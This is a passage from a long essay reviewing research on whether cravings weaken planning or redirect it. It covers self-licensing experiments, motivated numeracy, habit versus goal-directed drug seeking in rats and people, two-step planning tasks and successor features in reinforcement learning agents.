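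The limit also applies only to people's conclusions, which they don't always act on. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, whom Dill and Holton quote, points out that a person can reason correctly that she should not give in to an addictive desire and still find it hard to comply. Others think temptation usually corrupts the reasoning itself. Neil Levy argues that tempted people come up with arguments for giving in, lack the mental resources to reject them, and change their minds about what is best. Gary Watson describes a person defeated by appetite as "more like a collaborationist than an unsuccessful freedom fighter". Dill and Holton think both happen, at different stages. If so, a person who can't find a decent excuse is less likely to give in than one who can, but is still at considerable risk of doing so.

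### Reasons to eat the chocolate

*Self-licensing* is the psychological term for using reasons to allow yourself something that goes against your own goals. *Because I Am Worth It*, a 2014 review by Jessie de Witt Huberts, Catharine Evers and Denise de Ridder, distinguishes this from failures of self-control in which people are overwhelmed by impulse. In a 2012 experiment by the same psychologists, people who believed they had made more effort than the norm ate more snacks than people who had worked just as hard but didn't believe this. This shows that an excuse can increase eating, but in this and other earlier experiments the researchers supplied the excuse, so participants did not have to look for one.

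de Witt Huberts, Evers and de Ridder (2014), in *Thinking before sinning*, asked people to find the reasons themselves. They told 37 female students that they were taking part in a marketing study. Each woman sat at a table with a luxury chocolate bar under a cover. When the instructions told her to, she removed the cover and rated how tempting the bar was on a scale from 1 to 7. She then read that the makers intended it as an indulgence and wanted to know what reasons people had for eating it, and she wrote down as many of her own as she could think of. The analysis left out one woman who didn't meet the requirement that she cared about her weight and thought the chocolate was bad for it.

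The women gave 3.2 reasons on average, such as having passed their exams or wanting to make an evening with a boyfriend special. Women who found the bar more tempting tended to give more reasons, with a correlation of 0.36. In a companion study, 58 women chose from a list of 30 reasons and ticked 12 on average. The reason they ticked most often was having something to celebrate. The correlation between temptation and the number of reasons ticked was 0.31.

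These correlations fit the idea that desire sets off a search for excuses, but they also have a more ordinary explanation. A woman who loves chocolate has probably eaten it on many different occasions and can list more of them. The researchers also asked for the reasons, so the women might not have searched for any on their own. The lapse was hypothetical, and nobody had to decide whether to eat the bar.

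Hunger had almost no relation to the number of reasons in either study, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.06. This doesn't fit the expectation that a visceral state recruits reasoning. One possible explanation is that hungry people don't need excuses. The researchers did not count hunger or appetite as justifications, though these made up about a sixth of the reasons the women wrote. A hungry woman who wrote only "because I'm hungry" would have scored zero. The women's hunger also varied only as much as it does among students on an ordinary day.

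Van de Ven and colleagues changed how tempting the food was, so the more mundane explanation doesn't apply to their results. They showed people a picture of either a delicious-looking burger or a much less appealing one, and asked how good various reasons would be for eating it. In one experiment, 476 people first described a good deed they had recently done. Those shown the tempting burger rated the deed a better reason to eat it (3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those shown the other burger did (2.3). The ratings were similar (3.1 and 2.3) in another experiment, in which 463 people described something that had frustrated them.

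All four of those averages are below the middle of the scale. Even with the tempting burger in front of them, people mostly thought that having given to charity was a poor reason to eat it. Kunda's limit seems to have held, since temptation led people to rate the excuses higher but not to consider them good.

In the last of these experiments, students came to the laboratory for a series of studies that took about 45 minutes and paid €7. On their way out, 292 of them could take either an apple or a doughnut. For about half, the doughnuts came from a well-known doughnut shop, and for the rest from a supermarket. A separate group had judged the two kinds equally unhealthy. The students also rated, from 0 to 6, how tempting the doughnuts were and whether taking part in the studies was a good reason to reward themselves with one.

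| | Shop doughnuts | Supermarket doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Took a doughnut | 68% | 35% |
| How tempting | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Taking part as a good reason | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Van de Ven and colleagues think that temptation makes an excuse seem better, and that people then eat the doughnut partly because of the excuse. In their statistical model, this path accounts for less than a tenth of the indirect effect of the better doughnuts on choice, while almost two thirds runs through temptation alone. The model also can't establish whether the excuse came before the choice. Some students answered the questions before choosing and others afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference, so some students may have come up with their reasons after they chose. *Justification as Antecedent and Consequence of Self-control Failure* (Adriaanse and Prinsen, 2017) treats both orders as real possibilities.

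The students' ratings may not have been biased. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that taking part is an equally good or bad reason whichever doughnut is involved, but the students were judging it as a reason to reward oneself with a doughnut, and an excellent doughnut is a better reward than a dull one. Someone who had earned a treat could sensibly think that a supermarket doughnut wasn't worth the calories. This objection has less force against their finding that people thought "it is a Tuesday afternoon" a more acceptable reason to check their phone at work when the screen showed new messages, because that reason doesn't involve having earned a reward.

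Excuses may also help the goal they violate. In *Does Self-Licensing Benefit Self-Regulation Over Time?* (Prinsen, Evers and colleagues, 2018), 136 women answered questions about food temptations eight times a day for a week. When a woman had a good excuse to indulge, strong temptations came with less inner conflict than they otherwise did, so the excuse seems to have served the desire to eat. But after women had largely given in, those with a good excuse handled the next conflict better. This fits Ainslie's account of bargaining, in which the wish to give in and the wish to hold out both shape the excuse.

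### Whether better reasoners make better excuses

If people have a single capacity to reason that serves whichever motive is active, those with more of it should be better at serving their motives. The best-known evidence comes from politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a short test of *numeracy*, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results to interpret. In one version, the table was about a new cream for skin rashes.

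| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the patients who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. The cream can still look effective at first glance because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the cream helped. In another version, the numbers showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public.

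People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On gun control, they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their side. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who can do the calculation do it when they dislike the obvious answer, and otherwise accept that answer.

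Some of the difference could arise even if numerate people were no more biased than others. Someone who can't work out the percentages will usually get the table wrong whichever answer he hopes for, so his hopes can affect his score less.

Later tests have given less support to the claim that numerical skill makes the bias worse. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with an analysis they had fixed in advance, and did not find reliable evidence that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such link in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. People may still lean towards answers that suit their politics, but it now seems doubtful that numerate people do so more than others.

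This experiment is only indirect evidence about cravings. A person's political identity usually lasts for decades, while a craving can be set off by a smell and pass within minutes. The experiment does slightly resemble a craving, since a question about guns activates the political motive and a question about skin cream doesn't. But the participants were in no visceral state, so the results can't show how people reason under a strong drive.

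The participants were also judging evidence, and a wrong judgement can serve a motive. Planning how to satisfy a craving is different because it depends on true beliefs. A smoker may feel better if he believes that cigarettes do little harm, but believing that a closed petrol station is open won't help him get a cigarette. Skill may therefore make people much better at getting what they crave without making their excuses more biased.

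### From excuses to means

Dill and Holton's view of the stage after judgement is closer to ownership. They think that cravings move people automatically, while reflective desires, such as the wish to quit, need a self-control system that supports them. Part of their evidence is *ego depletion*, the finding that people who have just exercised self-control do worse at a second task that requires it. They wrote that this finding was widely accepted, but in 2016 Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard version of the experiment in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect.

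Dill and Holton's other evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. In a gambling task, these patients keep drawing from decks that pay well immediately but lose money overall, whereas healthy people learn to avoid them. Yet the patients typically have normal intelligence and can accurately predict the consequences of actions. If Dill and Holton are right that the damage leaves short-term desires in control of behavior, people can still predict consequences when far-sighted motives no longer control what they do. This counts against the version of suppression in which people give in because they can no longer see what will happen. It doesn't show that people use those predictions to satisfy short-term desires, since drawing a card takes no planning.

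They also doubt that addicts have a generally weak self-control system. Addicts don't seem to be worse than other people at controlling their attention or thinking analytically, and with the right incentives they can control even their addictive desires. This is evidence against suppression as a lasting condition, though addicts might still reason badly during a craving.

An addict can also get close to a drug without planning. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, whom Dill and Holton discuss, describe an abstinent addict who wonders afterwards why he turned down the street that leads to the dealers instead of the next one. They attribute this to unconscious habit, which is a good explanation if he had often walked that way before.

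## Studies of drug seeking and stress: whether a strong drive uses planning or weakens it

An abstinent addict who walks down the dealers' street out of habit might do so even on a day when he had no use for the drug, while someone who goes there to buy would stay home. Addiction researchers use this difference to test whether drug users and laboratory animals are pursuing the drug or only repeating past behavior. If drug seeking depends on what the addict expects to get, planning may be serving the craving, as the capture account says. If cues trigger drug seeking automatically, it doesn't require planning, which is closer to suppression.

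### The outcome devaluation test

The usual method is *outcome devaluation*, which has four steps.

1. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings a reward, such as a food pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the reward worth less to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings anything.
4. The experimenter compares how often the rat presses now with how often it pressed before, or with a rat whose reward has kept its value.

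The test depends on the third step, which psychologists call *extinction*. If pellets still arrived, the rat could find out that it no longer liked them and gradually press less, even if pressing were a habit. When no pellets arrive, the rat has a reason to slow down at once only if it expects pellets and knows that it doesn't want them. Its behaviour is *goal-directed* if it slows down and habitual if it doesn't. Tests on people work the same way, except that the experimenter can tell them that a reward is no longer available.

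A rat that proves goal-directed in the test has looked only one step ahead, which is much less planning than the smoker needs for his trip to the petrol station. Failing the test isn't strong evidence that a drive suppresses planning either, because an agent can act without planning when no strong drive is involved, as the driver does on her usual road home. A drive suppresses planning only if it makes behaviour less goal-directed.

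### Drug use as a goal

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) argues that addicts mostly pursue drugs as a goal. On this theory, people who become dependent expect more from the drug than other people do. For some of them, withdrawal, anxiety or low mood raises the drug's expected value further, until it outweighs their wish to abstain and they do what they know will get it. This is a theory of capture, at least for simple choices, because these states change how much people value the drug but not their knowledge of how to get it.

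Some of the evidence comes from studies of *economic demand*, which ask people how many drinks or cigarettes they would buy at each of a series of prices. More dependent people generally say they would buy more, and demand rises during withdrawal and after stress. Other studies have people choose repeatedly between a drug and another reward. In one experiment, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often. But they were no less responsive than the others when the food offer grew or the alcohol points were delayed, so they seem to have wanted alcohol more while still taking the alternative and the delay into account.

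People could make choices like these out of habit, so Hogarth uses devaluation tests. Smokers who have just smoked their fill or read health warnings immediately choose tobacco less often, even in extinction. In the experiment closest to the question of capture, Hogarth's team let smokers smoke until they had had enough, then put some in a good mood and others in a bad one. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, but those in a bad mood chose it more, although they had just smoked. In a second experiment, drinkers read a gloomy or cheerful statement before each choice, and the gloomy statements led people who drank to cope with their feelings to choose alcohol more often.

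When someone keeps choosing tobacco after smoking his fill, researchers normally conclude that he is acting from habit. Hogarth instead concludes that the smokers' bad mood raised the value of tobacco by more than satiety had lowered it. The increase in tobacco choices supports this, since a habit that ignores value should have left those choices unchanged. However, a bad mood might also make people act on their habits more vigorously, and the result holds only for smokers who said their mood had worsened. The smokers only chose between two responses they had already learned, so none of them had to work out how to get tobacco.

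Hogarth's review also contains some of the best evidence for suppression. Stress, drinking alcohol, expecting alcohol, drug-associated surroundings and lack of sleep have all made people or animals less sensitive to devaluation. Hogarth takes this to mean that many things can disrupt performance on the test, so a poor result isn't evidence of a mechanism specific to addiction. That may be right about addiction, but a tired smoker in a pub after a bad day faces several of these influences at once. If they make him less able to act on what he expects, suppression is partly true of him, even if it would be equally true of a tired non-smoker.

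The effect of mood also varies a good deal between people. Many studies found that more dependent drinkers were no more responsive to a bad mood than less dependent ones. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) reviewed experiments in which drug users chose between drugs and other rewards. More dependent users had a stronger overall preference for the drug, but dependence was not reliably related to how much drug cues, devaluation or punishment affected their choices. Bad moods increased drug choice most in people who said they used drugs to cope. If bad moods lead to capture, they may do so mainly in people who have learned that the drug brings relief.

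### A new puzzle every day

In most drug experiments, rats press the same lever thousands of times, which encourages habits. People who buy illegal drugs, however, have to find money and a seller, often in circumstances that change from day to day. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) therefore made 34 rats solve a new puzzle each day for 20 days to get cocaine (*Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior…?*).

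The cage held a lever, a wheel and a hole for the rat's nose. On the fifteenth day, for example, the rat had to press the lever four times and then turn the wheel twice. If it pressed a fifth time or put its nose in the hole, it had to start over. A tone sounded when it completed each part. When the rat finished the puzzle, a second lever slid out and supplied cocaine for five minutes. After a 25-minute wait, the rat could try the puzzle again.

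The rats got better at each puzzle during the day, but even late in a session only about 45 percent of their responses were correct. They also made attempts faster over the weeks, although the puzzles were getting harder. After the 20 days, they worked harder for cocaine than at the start. Of 15 rats that completed all the tests, five met at least two of three criteria for addiction-like behaviour: working hardest for cocaine, taking it despite the strongest shocks, and continuing to seek it when none was available. Before the puzzles began, these five had not differed from the others in how much work or shock they would accept.

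Habit theories of addiction predict that, as drug seeking becomes established, control over it moves to the *dorsolateral striatum*, a brain region that supports habits. Singer and colleagues found no sign of this. Blocking the chemical messenger dopamine there did not reduce the rats' efforts, and a low dose of the blocking drug increased them. Blocking it in the core of the *nucleus accumbens*, a nearby region involved in motivation, reduced their efforts.

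The rats solved a new puzzle every day, which they could not have done with a fixed sequence of movements. Rats can therefore develop addiction-like behaviour without a habit of drug seeking in that sense. It is less clear whether they planned. They could not have known the day's solution in advance, and they could have found it by trial and error, using the tones as cues to continue or move on. When Singer and colleagues switched the tones off for a day, the rats' efforts fell to the level they showed during the waiting periods. Singer and colleagues tested devaluation only in 12 other rats, which solved puzzles for sugar pellets. Those rats tried less when they were full, but nobody checked whether the cocaine rats would have tried less if cocaine had lost its value.

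The experiment also didn't compare rats with strong cravings to rats with mild ones, so it can't show whether a stronger drive would have made them better or worse at the puzzles. It does show that an animal seeking a drug can behave flexibly over several steps, which is hard to explain through ownership.

### The reply from habit theory

Everitt and Robbins (2015), in *Drug Addiction*, argue that people first seek a drug as a goal and can end up seeking it out of habit. Each rewarding dose strengthens the link between the surroundings and the behaviour, until the surroundings can set off drug seeking whether or not the person values the drug at that moment. They don't think habit alone explains addiction. In some users the habit becomes a *compulsion*, persisting despite the harm it does, and they attribute this partly to weaker control by the front of the brain. They also suspect that users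 who say they want the drug are partly explaining an urge to themselves after the fact.

Some of the best evidence that drug seeking can become a habit comes from rats that pressed one lever to gain access to a second, which delivered cocaine. Researchers changed the second lever so that it no longer delivered cocaine, then tested how often the rats pressed the first. Early in training the rats pressed it less, so they were acting for a goal. After much longer training they kept pressing. But when researchers inactivated the dorsolateral striatum in these well-trained rats, they again pressed less once the second lever was useless. Apparently they still knew what the levers were for, but habit had been overriding that knowledge.

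In one experiment, after a short history with cocaine, all the rats stopped seeking it when doing so risked a foot shock, but after a long history about 20 percent carried on. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* similarly classed 18 percent of its rats as highly compulsive. Persistence under punishment can also come from a strong desire for the drug, but Everitt and Robbins reply that the persistent rats did not necessarily show a stronger desire for cocaine on other measures.

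Everitt and Robbins also report that chronically stressed rats quickly stopped adjusting to changes in the value of a reward. This comes closer to showing a drive suppressing planning than the evidence about long training does, because stress made the rats' behaviour less goal-directed. But chronic stress also changed the structure of their brains, which a half-hour craving may not do.

Habit theorists can cite human evidence from an experiment by Karen Ersche and colleagues, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*. The researchers taught 72 people with cocaine dependence and 53 healthy volunteers which responses to pictures of animals earned points. They then told everyone that some outcomes were now worthless and to respond only when points were still available. The cocaine users responded for worthless outcomes more often than the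 volunteers did, but the two groups responded about equally often for valuable ones. In a second task, people pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist or the other. When the researchers disconnected one wrist, the cocaine users made no more unnecessary presses than the volunteers.

Cocaine addiction explained about 13 percent of the variation in habitual responding on the first task. Adding other factors raised this to 31 percent, and two of them, poor learning during training and the number of stressful events in a person's life, were stronger predictors than cocaine addiction. Hogarth could cite the result for poor learning in his favor, because someone who never learned which response earned which points can't use that knowledge later, and will look habitual even if he is trying to get as many points as possible.

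### How to read the tallies

Hogarth counted the published tests of both theories.

| Kind of test | Tests | Tests that supported habit or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation in human drug users | 11 | 3 |
| Two-step task, people at risk or varying in substance use | 9 | 4 |
| Persistence despite shock in animals | 15 | 4 |

In the last row, a test counted as support for compulsion if persistence had no relation to how much the animals valued the drug on another measure. In the other 11 tests, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more. In all three human devaluation tests that supported habit theory, drug users, or the more dependent users, also knew less about how the task worked. In the other eight human tests, their knowledge was accurate.

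The tallies are less damaging to habit theory than they look. If drug users were no different from other people, about one test in 20 would be positive by chance, and three in 11 and four in nine are well above that. The comparison is rough, because some tests shared participants and journals may be more likely to publish positive results, but it suggests that drug users differ from other people on these tests at least sometimes. The cause is disputed, and Hogarth attributes the difference to a general loss of attention or interest. A dependent smoker who needs a cigarette may not care about points for animal pictures, which would be capture but would still look like habit.

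Hogarth also objects that rats form drug habits mainly when they have a single lever. With two levers for different rewards they usually stay goal-directed, and people outside the laboratory nearly always have a choice. Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, found an exception. They let 25 rats choose between cocaine and water, and when the rats were thirsty, all but one preferred water. The researchers then gave them as much water as they liked, before the test and between choices. The rats drank about 80 percent less of the water they earned, but still chose it on 65 percent of trials. About half the time they chose water and then didn't drink it, giving up the cocaine for nothing.

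Over nine such sessions the rats gradually switched, until 88 percent preferred cocaine when they were full of water. To test whether the rats were now choosing according to what they currently wanted, Vandaele and colleagues made them thirsty again and added bitter quinine to the water. The rats mostly kept choosing the water, though they drank less and less of it. They seem to have learned a rule, to take water when thirsty and cocaine when not, and to have followed it without considering how the water would taste.

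This complicates the case for capture, because an animal whose choices change appropriately with its drives may only have learned to treat thirst as a cue, without planning for whichever drive is active. The habit also kept the rats from taking cocaine, so weak planning doesn't always make an animal more likely to act on a craving. Vandaele and colleagues had no comparison group without cocaine, so they could not tell whether the drug had caused the inflexibility.

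### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have since moved towards the view that animals with similar training can end up in different modes. *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum* (2026) trained 32 rats to seek cocaine and then devalued the response that delivered it. Seventeen rats counted as goal-directed, 12 as habitual and three as in between. The cut-offs were a little arbitrary, since a rat scoring 70 percent counted as goal-directed and one scoring 80 percent as habitual, but the rats clearly differed. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* links habits to persistence under shock. It argues that an ordinary habit gives way to goal-directed control when punishment starts, and that a habit that doesn't give way has become abnormal.

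The recent debate about addiction in people has been more about compulsion than habit. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argued that a definition of compulsion taken mainly from animal experiments falls short of what clinicians see in patients. In reply, Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, pointed out that Heinz and colleagues did not deny that addicts have habits, and accused them of stressing the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder while leaving out the similarities. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continued the exchange in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

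Newer reviews don't settle the dispute. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) lists reports of weaker goal-directed control in alcohol use disorder, binge eating disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, often in proportion to severity. Since two of these disorders involve no drug, the reports fit Hogarth's view that the weakness is general, though they also suggest that it is real. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) calls the human evidence for habit theory mixed. It also criticizes researchers for usually testing drug users in settings unrelated to drugs, which is a problem for both sides. Someone who plans well in a laboratory might plan badly in a bar, or might plan well there only to get a drink.

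### Planning scores under stress

The two-step task asks for slightly more foresight than outcome devaluation. Each first choice leads to its usual pair of options 70 percent of the time, and the payoffs drift, so people have to keep learning. Suppose the best option in the left-hand pair now pays off 80 percent of the time and the best in the right-hand pair 40 percent. Someone who uses a model of the task will value the first choice that usually leads left at

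0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68,

and the other first choice at

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Someone acting from habit only keeps a running score of how well each first choice has paid. Researchers assume that people mix the two methods, and estimate the mixture from

*Q* = *wQ*<sub>model</sub> + (1 − *w*)*Q*<sub>habit</sub>,

where *Q* is the value that guides the first choice. The *w* that best predicts a person's choices is the estimate of model-based control.

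A simpler measure uses how often people repeat their first choice. Suppose that when the usual pair came up, a woman repeats her choice 80 percent of the time after a win and 60 percent after a loss. When the rare pair came up, she repeats it 65 percent of the time after a win and 75 percent after a loss. A win makes her 20 percentage points more likely to repeat her choice after the usual pair and 10 points less likely after the rare pair, so her planning score is 20 + 10 = 30. Someone who only repeated choices that had led to a win would respond to wins the same way after either pair and would score 0.

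Otto and colleagues (2013), in *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, had some people put a hand in ice water before the task. People with a stronger stress response showed less model-based control, but their tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not change. The effect was larger in people with a small *working memory*, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Suppression predicts this result, and stress may produce it by taking up working memory that planning needs. Hogarth notes that giving people a second task that occupies working memory also lowers model-based control.

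The effect may depend on who is under stress. Radenbach and colleagues (2015) titled their follow-up *The interaction of acute and chronic stress impairs model-based behavioral control*, so a single stressful experience may impair planning less in people who are not chronically stressed.

Ice water is a good way to cause stress but a poor model of craving, because the pain gave people nothing to pursue in the task and winning points would not have relieved it. A lower score could mean that they planned less well or cared less about the points. Hogarth cites evidence that people use more model-based control when accurate performance earns them more. On that basis, a craving smoker who plans badly for money might still plan very well for a cigarette.

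An experiment could separate the three accounts by having smokers do the task for money in some rounds and for puffs of a cigarette in others, once while craving and once after smoking. Suppression predicts that craving will lower their planning scores in both kinds of round. Capture predicts that scores for cigarettes will stay the same or rise, while scores for money may fall because the smokers neglect those rounds. Ownership predicts that craving smokers will plan badly for cigarettes but as well as usual for money. The researchers would also have to check that the smokers understood the task, because of the problem Hogarth found in the devaluation tests.

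### Losses that cut a plan short

A bad feeling can also affect the planning process itself by ending the search of a particular path. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys and colleagues (2012) had people move through a set of linked positions, where each move won or lost money, to find the sequence that earned the most. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that the best route ran through large losses to reach later gains.

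Huys and colleagues found that people planning a series of moves tended to stop considering a route once it reached a large loss. For example, one route might lose 70 on the first move and win 140 on the second, for a net gain of 70, while another loses 20 and then wins 20, for a net gain of zero. Someone who stops at the loss of 70 never considers the 140, and takes the second route. The tendency persisted even when it substantially reduced people's winnings, and it was stronger than a simple dislike of losses could explain. It was also stronger in people with more symptoms of low mood, within the normal range.

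Nobody in the experiment had a craving, so it is only indirect evidence about temptation. But giving up a drug resembles the first route, because withdrawal comes first and the benefits come later. If a person's planning stops at the thought of withdrawal, he doesn't go on to consider the benefits, even though he could describe them if asked. Getting the drug usually involves no large loss at the start, so he can plan that route to the end. His planning would be weaker than usual, and what remained of it would tend to favour the drug. Low mood might therefore promote drug use in two ways, by raising the value of the drug, as Hogarth argues, and by making the alternative harder to think through.

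### A craving for salt

The rats that learned to prefer cocaine when full of water needed many sessions to do so. In another experiment, a new drive immediately changed what rats pursued. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*, taught rats that a certain lever sliding into the cage meant a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth. The rats disliked the water and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that produced their first strong appetite for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it before tasting any salt in their new state.

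A habit based on past rewards can't explain this behavior, because the rats' experience with the lever had all been bad. Once the rats had the new appetite, they must have used their knowledge that the lever meant salt to give the lever a new value. This is good evidence that active motives determine what knowledge is used for.

It isn't evidence that the rats planned. The lever didn't control the salt, which had arrived during training whatever the rats did, so approaching the lever was not a means of getting any. They needed only a stored prediction and a current value to go with it. A model of this kind is the *successor representation*, which summarizes how often each situation tends to lead to each of the others. The value of being in situation *s* is then

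*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′)*R*(*s*′),

where *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the stored expectation of reaching *s*′ from *s*, counting later visits for less, *R*(*s*′) is what *s*′ is worth at the moment, and the sum runs over every *s*′. If the lever always leads to salt, *M* is 1, and if the appetite changes the value of salt from −5 to +5, the value of the lever changes from −5 to +5 as well. No search is involved.

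The same formula could explain much of what a smoker does to get cigarettes. He has often walked to the corner shop and come home with cigarettes, so *M* links the shop to cigarettes, and the shop becomes attractive as soon as a craving raises *R*. An observer who saw him put on his coat and set off for a place several minutes away might well conclude that he had a plan. If he finds the shop shut, though, *M* is out of date. To think of the petrol station and the cash, he has to work out consequences he hasn't stored, and this step tests whether the craving has captured his planning. Outcome devaluation doesn't test for capture, because an animal with stored predictions would pass without any forward search.

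### Partly weakened and partly captured

A drive could both weaken planning and direct the planning that remains. The extent of each effect probably depends first on the drive's strength. Loewenstein expected people to respond sensibly to mild states and lose control in extreme ones, and the later experiments don't rule this out. Mild withdrawal may raise the value of a drug without taking up much working memory. Severe withdrawal may do both, so a person could want the drug more than ever but be worse at finding it. Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which the person always uses the drug, leaves out this possibility.

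Time pressure also affects planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a fast game in which people traced a path through discs that moved down a screen. When the demands on them grew, people looked fewer steps ahead or revised their plans less often, but were no less precise about the steps they considered. A hurried smoker may therefore plan fewer steps but still plan them well. He loses little by this if his habits can supply the rest. In the *plan-until-habit* model, which Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe, a person searches a few steps ahead and then uses a value stored from past experience in place of everything beyond.

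This changes one result in the earlier example, where the smoker's three-step trip scored −7.6 in a cold state and he stayed in. Suppose stress cuts his search to two steps but leaves his weights unchanged. He can foresee standing at the counter with cash, but not what follows. If he had no stored value for being there, he would see no point in the trip. But he has stood at that counter many times and enjoyed a cigarette a minute later, so being there might have a stored value of 3. The harm to his lungs comes too late to have affected that value much. The trip now scores 3 against 0 for staying at home, so he goes.

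His motives have the same weights as when he was calm, and he has planned two steps correctly. He goes because his search stopped before it reached the harm to his health. To an observer this would look like capture, although the cause is suppression. The observer could tell the two apart in an unfamiliar town, where a petrol station counter has little stored value for him. He would probably stay in his hotel if stress had only shortened his search. A craving that had changed his weights but left his planning intact would lead him to ask at reception where he could buy cigarettes at that hour.

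## Game-playing networks examined from the inside

An observer can only guess what the smoker was thinking when he stayed in his hotel room. With an artificial neural network, researchers can read every number it computes while choosing a move, change some of them and see what happens. Training sets the network's *weights*, which then stay fixed. The network computes its *activations* afresh from each input.

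In a network, capture means that one set of weights computes plans and the current input determines which goal the plans are for. Suppose a game rewards only food under a red light and only water under a blue one. Under capture, the same weights find the route to either. Training could instead produce two separate circuits, one that finds routes to food and another that finds routes to water. The two networks would play the game the same way, but damaging a set of route-finding weights would distinguish them, because it would disrupt both trips in the first network and only one in the second. Ownership would be a third arrangement, in which the planning weights find routes only to food and the network gets water through simple reactions.

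### Sharing by design

Engineers can build an agent that uses the same predictions for all its motives. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) extended the successor representation, the table of stored predictions that could explain the behaviour of the salt-craving rats. They describe each event by a list of features *φ*, such as how much food and water it brings. A list of weights *w* gives the current value of each feature, so the reward from an event is *φ*·*w*, the sum of each feature times its weight.

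Let *ψ*(*s*, *a*) be the total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later events discounted by *γ* per step:

*ψ*(*s*, *a*) = E[*φ*<sub>1</sub> + *γφ*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*φ*<sub>3</sub> + …].

Since *w* is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum, and the value of the action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*)·*w*.

The agent learns *ψ* once. When its motives change, only *w* changes.

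Barreto and colleagues mention an animal whose interest in food and water depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. Such an animal might stand at a fork, with a stream two moves away on the left and a berry bush two moves away on the right. It has learned two routines, one for reaching the stream from wherever it is and one for reaching the bush. If *γ* is 0.9, anything it reaches on the second move is weighted by 0.9, and anything it reaches on the fourth, after turning back, is weighted by about 0.73.

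| First move and routine | Predicted food | Predicted water |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then head for the stream | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left, then head for the bush | 0.73 | 0 |
| Right, then head for the stream | 0 | 0.73 |
| Right, then head for the bush | 0.9 | 0 |

When the animal is thirsty, say food is worth 2 to it and water 10. The best it can do after going left is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and after going right 0.73 × 10 = 7.3, so it goes left. When it is hungry, the two weights swap, and the same four predictions now give 7.3 for left and 9 for right, so it goes right.

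It needs both routines for this, because *ψ* always assumes some way of behaving after the first move. If the animal knew only the stream routine, even when hungry it would value left at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and right at about 1.5, so it would walk to the water despite a berry bush two moves away. Barreto and colleagues propose a remedy called *generalized policy improvement*. The agent stores predictions for several routines, revalues them all with its current weights and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that this does at least as well as any stored routine, provided the predictions are exact. If each value can be wrong by up to *ε*, the result can fall short by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), which is 2 when *ε* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.9.

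Successor features show that one set of predictions can serve many motives, but they are an imperfect fit for the dispute about cravings. The discount factor is part of *ψ*, so every motive that uses *ψ* must discount future rewards at the same rate. A reward on the tenth move counts at 0.39 of its full value with a *γ* of 0.9, but at only 0.002 with a *γ* of 0.5. One could imitate a craving by giving lung disease a weight of zero, but next week's cigarettes would then be discounted at the same rate as the health motive discounts next week's run. Motives with different goals can share *ψ*, but motives with different horizons would each need their own version, or a planner that works out consequences when needed.

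Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether an agent has a description of the world that doesn't depend on its goals. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, whereas someone hailing a taxi needs to represent the types of approaching vehicle and whether they are free. On their theory, a goal determines which differences between experiences the agent registers. If they are right, a smoker may plan from a different representation of the same street when craving than when calm. The planner could still be shared, because their formal treatment assumes that the agent keeps a fixed model of its environment and that goals change how it groups and ranks the possible courses of experience.

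### One learner for each need

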